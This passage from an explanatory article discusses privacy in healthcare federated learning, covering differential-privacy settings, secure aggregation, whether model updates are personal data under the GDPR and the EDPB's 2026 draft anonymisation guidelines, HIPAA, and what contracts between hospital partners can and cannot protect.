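Teams also have no agreed value of ε to aim for. One researcher told Kuo and colleagues that testing different values of ε and clipping bounds would give confidence. That works on public or synthetic data, but every test on patients' records uses some of the privacy budget. Several interviewees said it was hard to make substitute data resemble the real data, so the best setting in a test may not be the best in the hospitals.

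Small cohorts also make the choice harder. One researcher said datasets in their field typically have dozens to perhaps low hundreds of records per institution. The 13 cities in the HIV experiment had datasets of about that size, and a strict ε ruined the model. Another interviewee said client organisations often want the federated model to be as good as one trained on pooled data, even when they could never legally pool the data to check. Adding noise makes the model less likely to meet that expectation.

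Partners must also agree with each other. Each organisation's legal team has to approve the project, so a disagreement inside one organisation can delay all the others. Laws differ between countries, and sometimes between states or provinces. Even within one legal team, some people welcome federated learning as a way around restrictions, while others resist it because they care about the purpose of those restrictions.

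Partners may have different attackers in mind. In *Implementation challenges in privacy preserving federated learning* (2024), published by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool point out that researchers use several threat models even for a well-known attack such as poisoning, in which a client corrupts the training. One hospital may fear the server while another fears the other hospitals, and the two need different defences.

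Two interviewees from platforms thought homomorphic encryption required too much computation to consider for training. The amount of computation depends heavily on the size of the model. Encryption took almost no time in the Swedish registry study, but an image network may have a million times as many parameters as the models in that study.

Small cohorts and lost accuracy are reasons to avoid adding noise, but they don't explain why a federation would leave out secure aggregation, which hardly changes the model. The more likely reasons for leaving it out are a lack of expertise, the difficulty of setting it up, and the partners' trust in their coordinator.

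### Where the mistaken belief could come from

Researchers and companies often describe federated learning in ways that suggest it is private by itself. *Federated learning*, a 2025 paper on cooperation between regulatory authorities, calls the method "privacy-preserving" in its subtitle. *Advances in intelligent recognition and diagnosis of skin scar images*, a 2025 review, credits recent federated methods with improving accuracy "without compromising privacy". According to the abstract of *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, also from 2025, the method improves clinical discovery while protecting patient privacy.

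Companies that sell related products or services make stronger claims. *What Is Federated Learning?*, from the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, is subtitled "A Guide to Privacy-Preserving AI" and says that the server combines updates while keeping individual data private. *Federated Learning*, from the German IT consultancy inovex, says that organisations can use sensitive data "without revealing any information about it".

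The claim in the inovex post is too strong for any method that produces a useful model, but the post defines federated learning as a combination of federated averaging, secure aggregation and differential privacy. Most of the software described earlier doesn't apply differential privacy unless someone adds it. A reader who forgets that definition could install one of those packages and wrongly expect the promised protection.

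Sherpa.ai, which sells a federated-learning platform, titled one of its pages *EDPS Highlights Federated Learning as a Privacy Game-Changer*. The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its briefing *Federated Learning* (2025) lists benefits such as sending less data and avoiding a central store that attackers could breach, but it also says that nobody should assume the method solves all the problems. Sherpa.ai's page lists leakage through model updates and model inversion among the challenges, but its headline suggests the regulator had few reservations.

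These examples show what researchers and companies claim, but not what their readers believe. Specialists also use "privacy-preserving" as the name of a family of techniques, and many of them go on to discuss leaks, but a hospital manager who sees only the label has no reason to know this. In *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, Jacquemin (2026) makes a similar argument about the term "privacy-enhancing technology". Jacquemin accepts that keeping data local reduces exposure, but argues that many of the assurances people associate with federated learning come from the defences they add to it.

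People outside the technical teams may know little about federated learning. A manager at a healthcare platform told Kuo and colleagues that the people whose data a project will use often have "no idea what federated learning is". Other interviewees found it hard to explain privacy and secure computation to medical and IT staff. Someone who has never heard of federated learning has no false belief about it, but might form one if a colleague told them only that the data stay in the hospital.

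The technical teams probably know that keeping data local is not enough to protect privacy. Both the EXAM and FeTS papers mention differential privacy, and the FeTS team explained why it did not use it. The mistaken belief that keeping data local is enough, if it is common, is more likely among the people who approve federations than among those who build them. The engineers on a project may understand the risk while a committee approves the plan because "no data leave".

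An Austrian doctoral project funded by the netidee programme may help to fill this gap. The project planned to interview experts in June and July 2026, according to its interim report, *Advancing Privacy in Federated Learning* (netidee, 2026). On 28 July, *Designing a study to ask AI practitioners about privacy risk* (netidee, 2026) reported that the project was still recruiting and had not started the interviews. No results appear to have been published since.

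The proposed study would include people whom the earlier study mostly missed. The researcher wants to speak to data-protection officers, product managers and clinicians as well as engineers, and would include academic security researchers only as a separate comparison group. Participants would first describe the threats they consider realistic, then say what makes a leak acceptable and comment on a list of possible factors, such as how confident an attacker would need to be.

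Interviews like these could show whether clinicians and data-protection officers hold the mistaken belief, and why. Finding out how many hold it would take a survey of a defined group, such as everyone who approved a hospital federation in one country, with questions about what someone could learn from a model update or a finished model.

### Are updates and models personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Health data have extra protection, and an organisation may process them only on specific grounds, such as consent or scientific research. The GDPR doesn't apply to a model update that is anonymous, but if the update is personal data, a hospital needs a legal ground for sending it and the server's operator has legal duties too.

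Lawyers disagree about whether model updates are anonymous or personal data. *Federated Machine Learning, Privacy-Enhancing Technologies, and Data Protection Laws in Medical Research* (Brauneck, Schmalhorst and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 56 publications from 2016 to 2022. Some argued that updates are anonymous, because the coordinator never has access to the training data and several processing steps lie between the data and the update. This argument relies on the belief that keeping data local is enough, and the attacks described earlier are evidence against that belief. Others argued that updates encode features of the records, so they are personal data unless the federation adds further protection. Only six publications connected the legal questions with the technical ones.

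The review is less certain in its discussion than in its abstract. The abstract says that finished models are probably personal data too, and that secure multi-party computation and differential privacy together provide enough security to satisfy the GDPR. In the discussion, Brauneck and colleagues describe the status of finished models as uncertain and report a dispute over whether those two defences are enough to make a hospital's own model anonymous. Jacquemin follows the more cautious version, in which updates will often be personal data and the status of the combined model is much less clear.

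Europe's data-protection bodies have not set a general rule on whether federated learning is enough on its own. The EDPS wants data controllers to assess, when they design the system, whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what the clients exchange or from the finished model.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has published more detailed draft guidance. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) appeared in July and were open for consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, information is anonymous if the chance of identifying someone is insignificant in practice, even if it is not zero. Regulators should consider every means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, including hiring a specialist to carry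 out an attack.

The draft also builds on *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's highest court, under which the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. In a federation, whether information counts as personal data then depends on who receives it and what role they play.

| Recipient | What it receives | Whose ability to identify patients matters under the draft |
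|---|---|---|
| A company that runs the server on the hospitals' instructions | Updates, or their sum | The hospitals' |
| An institute that runs the server for its own research | Updates, or their sum | Its own, with any help it is likely to get |
| Another hospital in the federation | The shared model in each round | Its own, with any help it is likely to get |
| Anyone who downloads a published model | The finished model | That of everyone likely to obtain it |

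The first row matters most for the usual arrangement with a trusted coordinator. A company that only follows the hospitals' instructions can't argue that its lack of patient records makes the updates anonymous. The hospitals have those records, so they can run a membership test much more easily than a stranger can, and their updates are probably personal data from their perspective.

The judgment in *EDPS v SRB* also limits how much a hospital benefits when the recipient of its updates can't identify anyone. An organisation that collects personal data directly from people has to tell them who will receive it, and the court assessed that duty from the collector's perspective. If the updates are personal data in the hospital's hands, the hospital would therefore have to tell patients about the server's operator, even if the operator couldn't identify anyone.

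In its draft, the EDPB also warns against assuming that someone is unlikely to identify people because they have no motive, since motives are hard to prove and can change. It adds that a ban in a contract is not the same as a ban in law. A contract can support technical measures only if it is reliable, verifiable and enforceable. A promise from partners not to inspect updates is therefore weak evidence that the updates are anonymous.

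Federated learning is still lawful if updates are treated as personal data, but hospitals have to follow the GDPR when they share them. Jacquemin expects the full range of duties to apply in most cases, including a formal assessment of the risks to patients. Hospitals that jointly decide a project's purpose and methods may also share responsibility for it with the consortium or the server's operator.

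### Why noise does not make a model legally anonymous

Differential privacy and the GDPR set different tests. The GDPR's test concerns how likely a person is to identify an individual, which depends on what that person already knows as well as on what the model reveals.

At ε = 1, the insurer in the earlier example could go from 50% to 73% confidence that a patient was in the data. An insurer who started at 0.1% could reach only about 0.27%. The guarantee is the same in both cases, but a regulator might call the risk insignificant only in the second.

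No European regulator's guidance described here sets an ε below which a model is anonymous. The EDPB draft's three criteria are No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. In *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, digidata notes that the draft doesn't explain when to use differential privacy or any other specific technique. A hospital that adds noise therefore can't rely on a particular ε to be sure that the GDPR no longer applies.

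What counts as personal data also depends on where the federation adds the noise. If a trusted server adds it after averaging, the released model may be anonymous while the updates that reached the server remain personal data. The hospitals' original records remain personal data even if the model is anonymous, so local training still needs a legal ground. Errors such as a wrong formula or a round missing from the accounting would also undermine the legal argument, because the privacy guarantee it depends on would not hold.

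Differential privacy can still be good evidence of anonymity. The EDPB draft treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. A test that attacks a model and reports an average success rate could miss a patient with a rare condition, whereas a differential privacy guarantee covers every patient. A hospital would have a strong case for anonymity if the guarantee had a small ε and covered all of a person's records and the whole training run. A model trained without noise might also be anonymous if it is small enough and draws on enough patients that nobody could realistically learn about any one of them.

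Some of the literature that Brauneck and colleagues reviewed treats noise as a legal drawback for a federation, because it lowers accuracy and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. This argument is weak because the accuracy rule concerns whether an organisation's information about a person is correct. The EDPS warns against confusing this with whether data are good enough to train a model. Noise can make a medical model worse, but that is more a question of medical safety than of data protection.

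The law therefore gives hospitals a limited incentive to add noise. The GDPR requires jointly responsible organisations to agree on who does what, and it requires a contract when an organisation uses an outside company to process personal data. It does not require differential privacy. Using differential privacy may help a hospital show that it built privacy into the system, which the GDPR does require, but it reduces accuracy and does not guarantee an exemption.

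*Federated learning* says that the method supports compliance with both the GDPR and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health-privacy law, because sensitive data stay on local servers and only combined updates leave. It adds that securing the data is not enough, and that each participating agency needs its own legal basis for using them.

HIPAA offers two ways to treat health data as de-identified. An organisation can remove 18 listed types of identifier, such as names and most dates, provided it doesn't know of a way to identify people from what remains, or an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. A model update contains no names or dates, so it may look de-identified under the first method, but an attack might recover a record from it. The second method fits better because an expert could consider the number of patients,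 the number of local steps and the server's access. HIPAA also requires a contract with most outside companies that handle identifiable health information for a hospital, so American hospitals also have a reason to begin with contracts.

Neither anonymity nor differential privacy prevents every kind of harm. A model can accurately learn that people in one neighbourhood have a high risk of a disease, and an insurer could then charge all of them more, including people whose records were not in the training data. Jacquemin argues that the focus on identifying individuals draws attention away from such group harms. Even a federation with perfect privacy would need rules about how people may use the model.

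### What contracts can and cannot do

The best argument for relying on contracts is that hospitals already send complete patient records to cloud providers and outside laboratories under contract. An update reveals less than the records behind it, so a hospital that accepts a contract as protection for the records has even more reason to accept one for the update. The EDPS agrees that sharing updates carries lower risks than exchanging the full datasets.

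Contracts can also cover matters that noise and encryption don't, such as who owns the model, who may use it for which purpose, what happens if a partner supplies bad data, and how much a partner must pay for breaking the rules. Kuo and colleagues found that contracts give clients a legal way to retaliate and enough trust to take part. The partners in a hospital federation are few, known and likely to work together again, so a hospital caught attacking another's updates would lose far more than it could gain.

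If small federations could not rely on contracts, they might not form at all. If a hospital insisted on a strict ε, the federated model would probably be worse than one the hospital trained on its own data. Patients with a rare disease would then lose the benefit of a better model for the sake of protection against an attack that nobody has documented in a deployed federation.

This is a reasonable case for training without noise among known partners, but a weaker one against secure aggregation, which reduces accuracy only slightly. An interviewee from one client organisation expected that people would eventually not want to trust a single party.

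Contracts add no defence against the attacks themselves, as Kuo and colleagues note, and can deter an attack only if somebody might notice it. Partners can't detect a coordinator that secretly studies their updates, so the penalty may never apply. Auditors could check which files the coordinator keeps and who can open them, but few hospitals could do this as thoroughly as outsiders can now check Google's training program.

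Contracts also bind only those who sign them. The EDPB lists rogue employees, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies among those who might try to identify someone. A hacker who steals a coordinator's stored updates has no contract with the hospitals. The patients an attack would harm haven't signed one either.

A contract also can't fully solve the problem of withdrawal from a federation, because the shared model has already learned from the withdrawn data. *AI and federated learning*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists as a benefit that only the local site is affected if a patient withdraws consent. This is true of the stored records but not of the shared model, and the same article warns that locally trained models may still contain personal data. According to Kuo and colleagues, removing one client's influence under ordinary federated training means retraining from scratch.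 Several researchers they interviewed wanted methods for removing a client later.

The contract's clearest limit comes when the partners release the model. They can control the model by contract while it stays inside their hospitals, and a licence can extend some rules to a company that buys it. But once the partners publish the model, as the FeTS team did with its tumour model, anyone can copy it. Someone who already has a patient's scan can then test on their own computer whether the model was trained on it. A licence might forbid this, but the partners would have no way of knowing it had happened.

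How much such a test would reveal depends on the model, and a stricter contract would not change the result. Before release, the partners can reduce the risk by training on data from more patients, limiting overfitting, testing the model with attacks or adding noise, or they can decide not to release it. The EDPB also advises organisations to reassess anonymised data from time to time, because attacks improve and more outside information becomes available. After reassessing a published model, the partners can withdraw their own copy, but not the copies others have already downloaded.
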